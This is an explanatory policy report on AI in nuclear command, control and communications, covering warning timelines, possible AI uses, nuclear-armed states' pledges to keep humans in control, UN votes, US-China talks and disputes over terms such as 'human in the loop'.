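# Dialogue between nuclear-armed states on AI and nuclear command, control and communications

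## What are nuclear command, control and communications, and where does AI come in?

A proposed dialogue between nuclear-armed states on artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is meant to lower the risk of nuclear war. Its three main agenda items are common definitions, a commitment that people make every decision about using nuclear weapons, and a ban on attacking a rival's nuclear command systems with AI or with uncrewed vehicles and weapons.

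Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects attack, decides on nuclear use and sends orders to its forces. The United States is now replacing NC3 equipment that largely dates from the Cold War, and must decide how much AI the new equipment should contain. Meanwhile, arms control has weakened. New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). The report suggests that AI may now offer more room for agreement than other nuclear questions do.

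### Functions and components

American officials sum up the purpose of NC3 as "always/never", meaning that nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never work otherwise. These two requirements are in tension. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a Federation of American Scientists study of the US system, traces the tension to the late 1950s, when planners wanted both safeguards against accidental launch and guaranteed retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders.

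*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), by a retired lieutenant general who used to run the Pentagon's AI centre, sets out the five functions into which US doctrine divides nuclear command, control and communications. Situation monitoring means collecting and assessing information about a state's own forces, possible targets and events abroad. It includes early warning, which means detecting a missile attack and judging whether it is real. Planning means producing and revising plans for using nuclear weapons, officially called nuclear employment. In decision-making, leaders review the situation, consult one another and choose what to do. Force direction carries out their decision, which may be to launch, to stop or to disable weapons. Force management is the daily work of training crews and of deploying, maintaining and supplying the weapons.

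The American system's hardware is spread across the globe and in orbit. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and large radars in Alaska, Greenland and England cover the polar routes that missiles from Russia would take. The main command post is in the Pentagon, with a hardened alternate at Raven Rock in Pennsylvania. If an attack destroyed the command posts on the ground, aircraft could take over. The E-4B can carry the president, while the E-6B can send launch commands to land-based missiles and trails a long wire antenna to send very low frequency signals to submerged submarines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) repeats a count of more than 250 separate programs or pieces of equipment in the system. Experts disagree about which systems count as part of NC3. Some of its satellites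 mostly carry conventional military traffic, and this entanglement makes attacks on them especially dangerous.

Other states publish much less. In China, orders for a nuclear campaign would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, according to research reviewed in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2026). India's government stated in 2003 that only a Political Council chaired by the prime minister can authorise nuclear use.

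### A missile attack, minute by minute

If Russia fired land-based missiles at the United States, they would take about half an hour to arrive. Hays puts the warning time for an intercontinental attack at 15 to 30 minutes, depending on where the missiles start and the path they take. Hays describes what would happen in that time but doesn't say how long each stage would take, so the times given below for each stage are round approximations.

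Infrared satellites detect a missile's exhaust plume within about a minute of launch. Officers at the warning centres spend the next few minutes checking the signal and open the first of a series of secure conferences. After false alarms in 1979 and 1980, the Pentagon issued guidance calling for warnings to be confirmed by two independent sources that work on different physical principles, in practice infrared satellites and radar. Radar takes longer because the curve of the earth hides a missile from a ground station until it has climbed high enough. Confirmation might come ten to fifteen minutes after launch.

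By then a missile attack conference has brought in the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. A military aide opens the briefcase that holds the war plans. The president picks an option, or none, and proves his identity with codes from a card.

Carrying out a launch order also takes time. Pentagon staff turn the president's choice into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted order. Launch crews authenticate it, at least two people must act together, and the missiles have to leave their silos before the incoming warheads land. If these steps take five minutes, a president who waits for radar has ten to fifteen minutes to be briefed and decide, provided everyone is already on the line. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs of having six minutes to decide. If the missiles came from a nearby submarine,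 the whole sequence would have to fit into a few minutes.

The deadline exists because the land-based missiles sit in known places. Launch on warning means firing them after detecting an attack but before its warheads arrive, and no one can recall them if the warning proves false. A state can also wait to respond until the first nuclear explosions, or until the entire attack is over. The United States keeps elements of all three options in its plans and deliberately does not disclose which it would follow. Hays explains this as calculated ambiguity, because an enemy who cannot predict the response has less reason to risk a surprise attack.

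A state can safely wait only if it has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Submarines at sea and missiles on mobile launchers provide most of this capability because they are hard to find. NC3 must survive too, or no order will reach them. When all rivals have forces that can survive an attack, none gains much by striking first or has to act on the first alarm. Strategists call this strategic stability.

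AI can disturb nuclear stability even if it isn't used in command systems. Shanahan says it would be especially destabilising if AI-enhanced surveillance could reliably find mobile launchers and submerged submarines. A government that expected to lose its retaliatory force would feel pressure to use it early. Chinese scholars have worried about this for years. In a 2018 Tsinghua University report that Saalman summarises, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng argued that AI could do harm just by weakening confidence in a retaliatory force, even if the force survived. They also listed countermeasures, such as deceiving the other side's detection systems, and thought better reconnaissance might sometimes calm a crisis by giving leaders more credible information. AI could therefore weaken or strengthen stability, depending on whether methods of finding nuclear forces improve faster than methods of hiding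 them.

### Fixed rules and learning machines

Nuclear command used automation long before today's AI. In the 1950s the United States began building SAGE, an air defence network whose computers processed radar data and guided interceptors towards bombers. Early missile-warning radars automatically filtered cluttered returns, and by the 1970s warning satellites could separate missile plumes from background heat. These systems followed rules written by programmers, such as raising an alert when a signal met certain conditions.

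The best-known case is Perimeter, a Soviet system that entered service in the mid-1980s and that Western writers often call the Dead Hand. It was meant to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. In the usual account, senior leaders would switch it on during a crisis. The system then checked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and for a loss of contact with the high command. If it found both, authority passed to a small duty crew in a protected bunker, who could launch special rockets that would broadcast the launch order to the surviving forces. On this account, people still made the last decision, but they were a few junior officers rather than the country's leaders. Perimeter was also stabilising in one respect. Retaliation no longer depended on the leaders' survival, so they could wait if they doubted a warning. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's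 missile forces, said in 2011 that the system existed and was on duty.

Nothing described so far requires machine learning. A machine-learning program finds patterns in a large set of examples and applies them to new cases, so no one has written down the rule it follows. The Federation of American Scientists separates predictive systems, which classify, forecast or flag anomalies, from generative ones, which produce text, images or other media. A program that spots missile launchers in satellite photographs is predictive, while the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are generative.

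For nuclear command, the important difference between written rules and trained models is how they fail. Engineers can read a written rule and work out when it will misfire, but they often cannot explain why a trained model gave a particular answer. An enemy may also have tampered with the model's training data, and its accuracy can drop when conditions differ from those in that data. This last weakness is serious because no state has ever suffered an attack by nuclear missiles, so a model meant to recognise one has to learn from test launches, exercises and simulations.

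### Three places for AI

The uses now under discussion fall into three areas: strategic warning, decision support and adaptive targeting.

In strategic warning, AI would combine data from many sensors and help tell real launches from false ones. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) gives several examples. Software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with signatures on file, or detect that odd readings come from a broken sensor. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. These are narrow tasks, and engineers can check the results against real launches. Judging whether a real launch is an attack is harder and, as Agahi points out, requires political and military context that the software may lack.

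Decision support is software that gathers, interprets or ranks information and options for a human decision-maker. Hays imagines something like a war game run in near real time, which would suggest how an adversary might react to each American move and point out options that tired officials had missed. The data for this use are much poorer, because there are few past nuclear crises to learn from and the intentions of those involved are often still disputed. In February 2025, the Federation of American Scientists held a workshop with 30 specialists from government, universities and think tanks. They placed decision support among the higher-risk uses of AI, along with planning and targeting, and singled out attempts to predict what an adversary will do.

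Adaptive targeting means revising attack plans as events unfold. US Strategic Command already supplements its prepared plans with options that its planners tailor to the crisis. AI could speed this up by estimating which forces have survived an attack or by matching weapons to moving targets. Conventional forces are further along in this than nuclear forces. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes software agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) built for this purpose. Similar tools may well reach nuclear planning, though this is a guess.

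Supporters hope mainly that AI will give leaders more time. Hays argues that if AI made warning data clearer sooner, more people could confer for longer before the president had to choose. AI can shorten the checking and combining of data, which takes a few minutes at most, but it can't make a satellite register a launch before it happens or let a ground radar see past the curve of the earth. An extra minute or two would still be worth having when the leader has about ten minutes to decide.

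It is less certain that leaders would keep those minutes. Some workshop participants feared that quick analysis would instead encourage quick decisions and speed up the whole conflict. People also tend to defer to machines when they should doubt them, a problem known as automation bias. The participants noted that changes in doctrine might gain as much time with less risk, and that the United States had no agreed method for comparing such changes with AI. Deciding not to launch on warning would remove the half-hour deadline, provided that enough weapons and enough of NC3 could survive an attack.

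### What states are known to be doing

Two well-placed sources from 2025 appear to contradict each other on AI in the United States' NC3. Shanahan wrote in September that there was "no evidence" that any nuclear-armed state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3. Three months earlier, the Federation of American Scientists had reported broad agreement at its workshop that AI was already present in parts of the US system, mainly in early warning and signals processing. Much of the conflict comes from the meaning of "AI", since the workshop counted rule-based programs that merge warning data as "classic AI". According to its report, the United States is probably exploring how to use machine learning, and it is unclear whether it is considering generative AI. Even so, Shanahan's statement seems too strong, because in March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told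 the Senate that the command "will use" machine learning to speed up human decisions, and spoke of bringing it into the architecture of nuclear systems. Cotton added that AI would remain subordinate to human authority.

Later reports describe AI moving slowly into supporting roles in NC3. Hays found in January 2026 that the US government had made no explicit decision to put AI into the points in NC3 where people make critical choices. In June, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to intelligence analysis, planning and office work, although work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity continued. In force management, the Air Force wants a single AI interface to Minuteman III maintenance data now spread across some 60 disconnected systems, according to TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80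 years*.

*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a September 2026 Pentagon request to industry for software that merges video, satellite imagery, radar data and classified intelligence into alerts with a confidence score, within five seconds of the data arriving. The alerts should suit an analyst in the loop, who must approve an action before the system takes it; a human on the loop, who watches and can step in; or a fully automated process. The request concerns missile defence and threats in space, so any nuclear role is an inference, but a reasonable one because the upgraded early-warning radars serve both missile defence and nuclear warning.

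China has published less about its nuclear command, and most of what outsiders know comes from technical journals, the press and industry. Using these sources, Saalman lists AI-enabled functions in radars, early-warning platforms and the guidance of the DF-26 missile, which can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. A Chinese government white paper of November 2025 names strategic early warning, command and control, and rapid response among the capabilities the country is building. None of this shows that China uses AI in the process that leads to a nuclear decision. Saalman considers it plausible that AI would help China's rocket forces sift warning data, but does not claim that it has done so.

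There is even less public evidence about India. A defence ministry task force mentioned nuclear uses of AI in 2018 without giving details, and a long official survey of military AI from 2022 does not contain the word "nuclear". There are indications that AI is used in manufacturing India's nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi missiles, but that is not a command function. Public evidence about Russia mostly concerns Perimeter, an old automated system, and Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo under development, which is a weapon and not part of a command system. Claims that Russia has put machine learning into its warning or command networks are inference.

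Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop warned that these gaps may lead governments to assume the worst about a rival, for instance that it has connected its warning sensors directly to its missiles. A state that believed this would have reason to fear that a false signal could start a war. It might respond by preparing its own forces to launch more quickly, even if the rival had automated nothing.

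## What have nuclear-armed states already promised and discussed?

A government can calm such fears by saying publicly which tasks it will leave to people. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have done so in some form, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a collection of official statements last reviewed in July 2026. The seven are India, Pakistan and the P5, the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The collection has no statement from North Korea, or from Israel, which does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons.

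All of these promises are political, and no treaty obliges any state to keep people in charge of nuclear use. The Association describes the overall position as a "broad but loose consensus", and it is loose in its wording.

### The statements of 2022 to 2026

In early 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US Congress and president, recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". It also recommended that the United States hold separate talks with Russia and China about how AI might affect a crisis.

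The oldest national promise in the Association's collection comes from the British government's defence AI strategy of June 2022. The government promised to preserve "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems".

The sentence that most later texts borrow came a few weeks later, in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States for the August 2022 conference to review the NPT. The three governments wrote that they "will maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". They presented this as long-standing policy, in a list of items about reducing nuclear risks. The paper never mentions AI, so the promise applies equally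 to older kinds of automation. In another item, they said that their procedures give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". They did not explain how they put either promise into practice.

In October 2022 the Biden administration included a version of the joint sentence in its Nuclear Posture Review, the document in which a new administration sets out its nuclear policy. It said the United States would "maintain a human 'in the loop'" for the same critical actions. It also specified that the decisions were those "by the President to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment", although the joint sentence had not mentioned ending nuclear use.

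Washington then tried to extend the promise to every country. In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, where the State Department launched a voluntary political declaration with 12 proposals. The nuclear proposal, which the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* quotes in full, was the 2022 sentence with "States should" added at the front. Washington omitted this proposal from the revised declaration it issued that November for other governments to endorse. American policy stayed the same, since the posture review still stood, but the dozens of governments that later endorsed the declaration made no commitment on nuclear weapons by doing so.

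More than 50 states, including China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, also agreed a "call to action" at the Hague summit. It contained only a general pledge that people would "remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when armed forces use AI. The hosts did not invite Russia, because it had invaded Ukraine.

The second REAIM summit, held in South Korea in September 2024, produced an outcome document called the Blueprint for Action. It describes human control as "especially crucial" for nuclear weapons and repeats the 2022 wording. The Arms Control Association lists the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan as endorsing the Blueprint, but not China, Russia or India.

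Two months later China accepted shorter wording. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also discussed the need to weigh risks more carefully when developing military AI. This was the two governments' first joint position on AI and nuclear use.

The US Congress added its own version in December, in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025. The section makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision about using nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". A positive action is something a person has to do, such as turning a key, so failing to object would not count. The section is a statement of policy, which is weaker than a prohibition.

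The second Trump administration has kept the commitment. It repeated the 2022 sentence with France and the United Kingdom in October 2025. In its national report to the 2026 NPT review conference, it said it would "retain – in all cases – a human 'in the loop' for informing and ..." any presidential decision to start or stop nuclear use.

France's report to the same conference referred to the 2022 promise. Russia's report was more general. According to an unofficial machine translation, Russia said it ensures that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in nuclear matters, and mentioned "strict oversight" by the top military and political leadership. In an earlier comment on a UN resolution about military AI, Russia called human control over weapons that use AI "an important constraint", but opposed writing terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements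 because international law does not clearly define them.

China returned to the subject in its November 2025 white paper on arms control. The government called it essential that people "take the ultimate responsibility" and wanted "all relevant weapons systems" kept "under human control to prevent unauthorized actions". India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control".

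Pakistan has been less direct. In a comment to the UN, it noted that some states had promised to retain "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions", supported this principle, and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. But it did not explicitly say that its own forces follow the principle. Its comment also uses the phrase that Russia wants to keep out of agreements.

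NPT members did not turn these national statements into a joint one. Their 2026 review conference ended in May without consensus on an outcome document, even though, according to Perry World House, the chair had cut the draft to the treaty's most basic principles.

### How far the words reach

In the half-hour sequence described earlier, satellites, radars and analysts inform the president, the president decides, and Pentagon staff and launch crews execute the decision. The formula that Biden and Xi agreed, "the decision to use", covers only the middle step. The American, British and French wording, "informing and executing", also covers the steps before and after it.

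Suppose a state let software merge its satellite and radar data, declare that an attack was under way, discard all but one of the possible responses and show that one to the leader. If the leader approved it, the state would have kept to the Lima formula, because a person would have made the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would have much more trouble showing that it had kept to the 2022 sentence, because no people would have helped produce the information that convinced the leader an attack was under way. The Lima formula would also let machines do everything between the leader's order and the launch, which would again be harder to reconcile with the 2022 sentence.

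The longer sentence is also limited, because it requires human control and involvement only for actions "critical to" informing and executing a decision, and each government judges for itself which actions those are. Early-warning radars have filtered out clutter without human help for decades, and the three governments presumably do not regard this as a breach of their promise. The dialogue's first agenda item covers what the terms should mean.

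Read literally, the 2022 sentence covers only the actions that inform and execute "sovereign decisions" and leaves implicit that people must make the decisions themselves. That is almost certainly the intended meaning, and the posture review removes the doubt for the United States by naming the president. A treaty drafter would still want to close the gap, most simply by using both formulas together.

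The texts also differ on who the human must be. In the American documents it is the president, and the British strategy promises "political" control. The Lima formula would be met by any human, even the few duty officers who, on the usual account, would have had the final choice under Perimeter. Russia's 2026 report mentions the highest leadership, but as a source of oversight.

Even the American wording has changed. The 2022 posture review promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The 2026 report drops "all actions critical to" and adds "in all cases". One could read the newer version as requiring a person somewhere in the process of informing the president, where the older one required a person at every critical step. The Arms Control Association treats the 2026 text as a reaffirmation of the old policy, which is probably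 right, because the same administration had repeated the full 2022 sentence seven months earlier. Section 1638 is narrower, since its clause on human action covers only the execution of decisions.

The table sorts the statements by the steps they cover. The entries for China, India and Russia involve some interpretation because those countries' statements are worded in general terms.

| State | Main wording | Informing the decision | The decision to use | Carrying it out |
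|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" (2022, 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France, United Kingdom | Human control of actions critical to "informing and executing" (2022, 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control"; endorsed the 2024 Blueprint | Through the Blueprint | Yes | Through the Blueprint |
| China | Human control over "the decision to use" (2024); weapons "under human control" (2025) | No | Yes | Partly |
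| India | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" under human control (2026) | No | Yes | No |
| Russia | People play a "decisive role" (2026) | Unclear | Probably | Unclear |
| Israel, North Korea | No known commitment | – | – | – |

North Korea, by contrast, adopted a law in September 2022 that requires its forces to launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The law does not mention AI, and "automatically" may well refer to standing orders to officers.

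Every government in the table's first six rows accepts human control of the decision itself, the step where such a commitment requires them to give up the least. Perry World House observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons by itself, though they have not formally renounced one. No state is known to want such an algorithm. Armed forces do want AI for warning and decision support, which come under the "informing" step. Neither China nor India has made any promise about that step, and Russia may not have either.

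### Votes at the United Nations

In 2025 Mexico led an effort to win support from all UN members for a broader rule. Its delegate told the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, that consultations had begun in July and that the draft resolution would create no new process and need no money (transcript of *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, United Nations, 2025). The Assembly adopted the draft as resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025.

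In its 2025 resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, the UN General Assembly demanded that, until all nuclear weapons are eliminated, "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems", whether or not they include AI. It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that systems containing AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asked them to tell international forums, voluntarily and as far as national security allows, how they put these policies into practice. Such resolutions are not legally binding, but the demand goes further than any nuclear-armed state's own promise because it covers the entire command system, including parts that are clearly not critical to a decision.

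The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of them have nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state seems to have voted in favour. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that all nuclear-weapon states either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, which is not among the nine, must have abstained. Pakistan probably did too. India abstained in the First Committee a month earlier, when the vote was 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

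Three of the states that voted no, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, explained their votes jointly. Their *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered on 31 October after the committee vote, said that the text did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI and repeated their 2022 promise word for word. They voted against the resolution even though its preamble takes note of that promise, which it credits to France and the United Kingdom, and of the Lima statement by China and the United States.

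Their objection has some basis. The preamble discusses malfunction, intrusion, bias and hallucination at length, but the only benefits of AI it mentions concern disarmament, such as better verification. It does not mention that AI might make a false alarm easier to recognise. Even Switzerland, which voted in favour, said that the resolution could have done more to show how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). The Swiss delegate also thought that one paragraph confused the risks of digital systems in general with those of AI. Japan called the topic important and praised Mexico's efforts but abstained, citing the need to balance risks and opportunities.

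India gave a fuller explanation than any other nuclear-armed state. Its delegate told the committee that humans would take any decision to use India's nuclear weapons, and acknowledged that AI in NC3 raises questions. But the delegate also argued that the subject was complex, that states did not share an understanding of the concepts, that AI might improve nuclear command, and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. These objections concern the text's vagueness and tone, and a more precise text might meet them.

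Russia's reasons are harder to establish. It had earlier complained about undefined terms, and it may have voted as it did because the resolution relies on "human control and oversight" without saying what either involves.

The three allies' votes on a second resolution that day, about military AI in general, suggest that their motives differed. It passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. France and the United Kingdom neither opposed it nor abstained, so they apparently objected to the nuclear text in particular. The United States opposed both resolutions, although it had supported a similar general one in 2024. Klare reports that the American delegation warned that the general text might lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". A better-balanced nuclear resolution might therefore gain the support of France and the United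 Kingdom but not of the United States, at least while the present administration objects to the UN dealing with AI at all.

Some states thought the sponsors had conceded too much. Egypt, which voted in favour, regretted that the text had lost much of its original ambition during the consultations, and complained that the nuclear-weapon states had not supported it anyway.

The general resolution led to a meeting in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, where UN members and non-governmental organisations held an "informal exchange" on military AI. It was the first such exchange under UN auspices, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). Resolution 80/23 also put AI in nuclear command on the provisional agenda of the Assembly session that opened in September 2026. It is unclear whether states have voted on a new text since then.

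The most recent appeal came at a UN conference on 4 December 2026. The 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned about the use of AI, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). None of the 75 countries has nuclear weapons.

### Talks between governments

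Official talks have mostly involved the United States and China, with separate channels for arms control and AI. In November 2023, American and Chinese officials met in Washington for their first arms-control consultations in almost five years. That same month, Biden and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their governments' dialogue on AI. White House and State Department officials led the American delegation, and the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese one. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting.

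Two months later, on 17 July 2024, the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian announced that China was suspending talks on a new round of arms-control consultations with the United States, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The only sentence on nuclear weapons and AI that the two countries have agreed is in the Lima statement, which their leaders made that November while their arms-control officials were not meeting.

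In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found "no active discussions" among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put human control into practice or enforce it.

Contacts picked up in September 2026, when Xi spent three days in Washington. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and planned an AI dialogue for November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The one-page Chinese statement gave few details. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make the relationship's stability "more durable and institutionalized".

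None of these steps was announced as a nuclear measure. The governments have not published a definition of "AI-related incident", which could cover a cyberattack by a commercial model as well as a fault in a military one. The military memorandum may matter more for NC3 because it concerns the people who would have to explain a strange signal or a stray drone during a crisis. It is unclear whether the AI dialogue took place in November as planned.

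Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific economic summit. On 20 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI ("super intelligence") is the administration's name for AI. Bessent added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

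This is both broader and weaker than the Lima statement. It covers all major military action, which surely includes a nuclear strike, though Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons. But it requires only that people be "involved", where Biden and Xi had spoken of "control". Taken literally, the phrase about decisions "that SI makes" allows the machine to decide as long as a person takes some part. A treasury secretary speaking on television may not have weighed each word, and there is no agreed text to check his words against. Voice of America reported in November that the understanding appeared in no written statement released after the talks. China's account, which Catherine Thorbecke quotes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". That wording is stronger but does not refer to military decisions.

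Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, by late November, neither the US nor the Chinese government had explained how the understanding would work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

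## Can the states agree on what the terms mean?

An agreement on AI in nuclear command would depend on a few terms that governments use differently. "AI" determines which software the agreement covers, and "NC3" determines which parts of the nuclear system it covers. "Human control", "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" describe what a person must do. The phrase "critical to informing and executing", from the 2022 promise by France, the United Kingdom and the United States, determines when the person must do it. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found that no government has fully spelled out which actions that phrase covers. Two governments could sign the same text, follow their own readings of it in good faith, and each conclude that the other had cheated.

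### Which software, and which systems?

A broad definition of AI covers a lot of old equipment. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which American experts compiled for an unofficial dialogue with Chinese counterparts, defines AI as "the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence", such as recognising patterns. Radar operators once picked missiles out of clutter by eye, so the filters that took over this work decades ago arguably qualify. The glossary has a separate entry for machine learning, and an agreement limited to machine learning would not cover the old filters.

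There is a good argument for the narrower scope, which would limit an agreement to machine learning. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, points out that the rule-based programs already in NC3 do well when inputs and outcomes are predictable, while deep learning, which uses many-layered networks, brings a different and larger set of problems. But the narrower scope also has a serious gap, because it would permit a modern copy of Perimeter, the Soviet system for guaranteeing retaliation, which seems to have worked by fixed rules.

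American and Chinese usage of "NC3" differs too. The US definition covers all the infrastructure for the five functions described earlier, including early warning. In China, according to Su and colleagues, the term refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command-and-control systems. Their source is an outside reading of Chinese usage, a study for the US-based China Aerospace Studies Institute, and Beijing might define the term differently in talks. If the reading is right, Chinese officials might not regard radars and satellites as part of NC3, as American officials do.

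Even the American definition leaves out relevant systems. US doctrine distinguishes nuclear command and control, the president's authority over nuclear operations, from NC3, the means of exercising it. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems. Shanahan notes that many ordinary sensors, networks and intelligence programmes also feed into nuclear decisions without belonging to NC3. One example is Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse imagery. A president could unknowingly receive a briefing shaped by such software, and an agreement limited to NC3 would not cover it.

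### What must the person do?

The Arms Control Association explains "in the loop" with a definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012. A person is in the loop if a weapon requires "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". A person on the loop can only step in to stop the weapon. These definitions suit weapons, but a warning radar doesn't engage anything, so negotiators would have to decide whether a label on a screen, an alarm, or a recommendation to the leader takes the place of the target.

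For conventional weapons, the Pentagon has since dropped the word "loop". Horowitz (2025), whose office rewrote the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive deliberately omits the word because it suggests constant supervision, which many existing weapons don't have. The directive instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which means that a person makes an informed decision before force is used.

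The Phalanx gun, which has defended American warships since 1980, shows the difference. When more missiles arrive than an operator can track, the operator can switch the gun to automatic, and it then fires without anyone approving each target. Nobody is then in the loop by the 2012 definition. Its use still meets the judgment standard, because a commander authorised it and an operator chose the mode.

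If the judgment standard applied to nuclear weapons, it would allow a leader to switch on an automatic retaliation system during a crisis, because the leader would have made an informed decision beforehand. Horowitz treats nuclear weapons as the exception, and considers the "loop" wording of the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review awkward but defensible for them. The United States therefore has two standards, and Saalman warns that this could complicate rules for systems that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. It isn't obvious which standard applies to targeting software on a bomber that may be carrying either.

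Another qualification in American policy concerns intent. According to DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026), the White House forbids agencies to use AI "intended to" remove a human in the loop from critical nuclear actions. Software meant only to advise would presumably comply, even if officers came to follow its advice without checking it.

China may mean something looser by "human control". In a 2021 paper for the UN talks on conventional weapons, it said that "relevant weapon systems" must be under human control and called for efforts to "ensure human suspension at any time". Someone who can suspend a running system is "on the loop" but not necessarily "in the loop". The Lima statement of 2024 applied "human control" to nuclear use without defining it, and China's 2025 white paper again referred to "relevant" weapons. Saalman notes that the white paper's official English translation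 also introduced a new term, "human primacy". Saltini, who organised confidential discussions among experts from the P5, found that all five states accept the idea of humans in the loop, but that it was unclear how far their interpretations overlap.

### Russia's objection to the vocabulary

Russia objects to several of these terms. In a 2024 submission to the UN on autonomous weapons, it called it inappropriate to introduce "meaningful human control" or the "form and degree of human involvement". It argued that such categories "have no general relation to law" and only politicise the discussion. In a later submission on military AI, it extended the objection to "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and to several technical qualities, including predictability, reliability and explainability. In a June 2026 paper, the Russian Federation (2026) still referred readers to the military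 AI submission for its principles.

The legal objection is fair, because states have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014 without settling what "meaningful human control" requires. The United States also rejects the phrase, but for a different reason. Horowitz says it implies more supervision than many guided weapons already in service receive. Since the two largest nuclear powers both reject the term, a nuclear dialogue has little to gain by insisting on it.

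Russia's position is harder to defend as an argument against holding talks at all. Su and colleagues report that Russia has called discussion of frameworks for governing AI premature because states lack a common understanding. Talks can't begin if states must share an understanding before they discuss rules but may not use the terms in which others express theirs.

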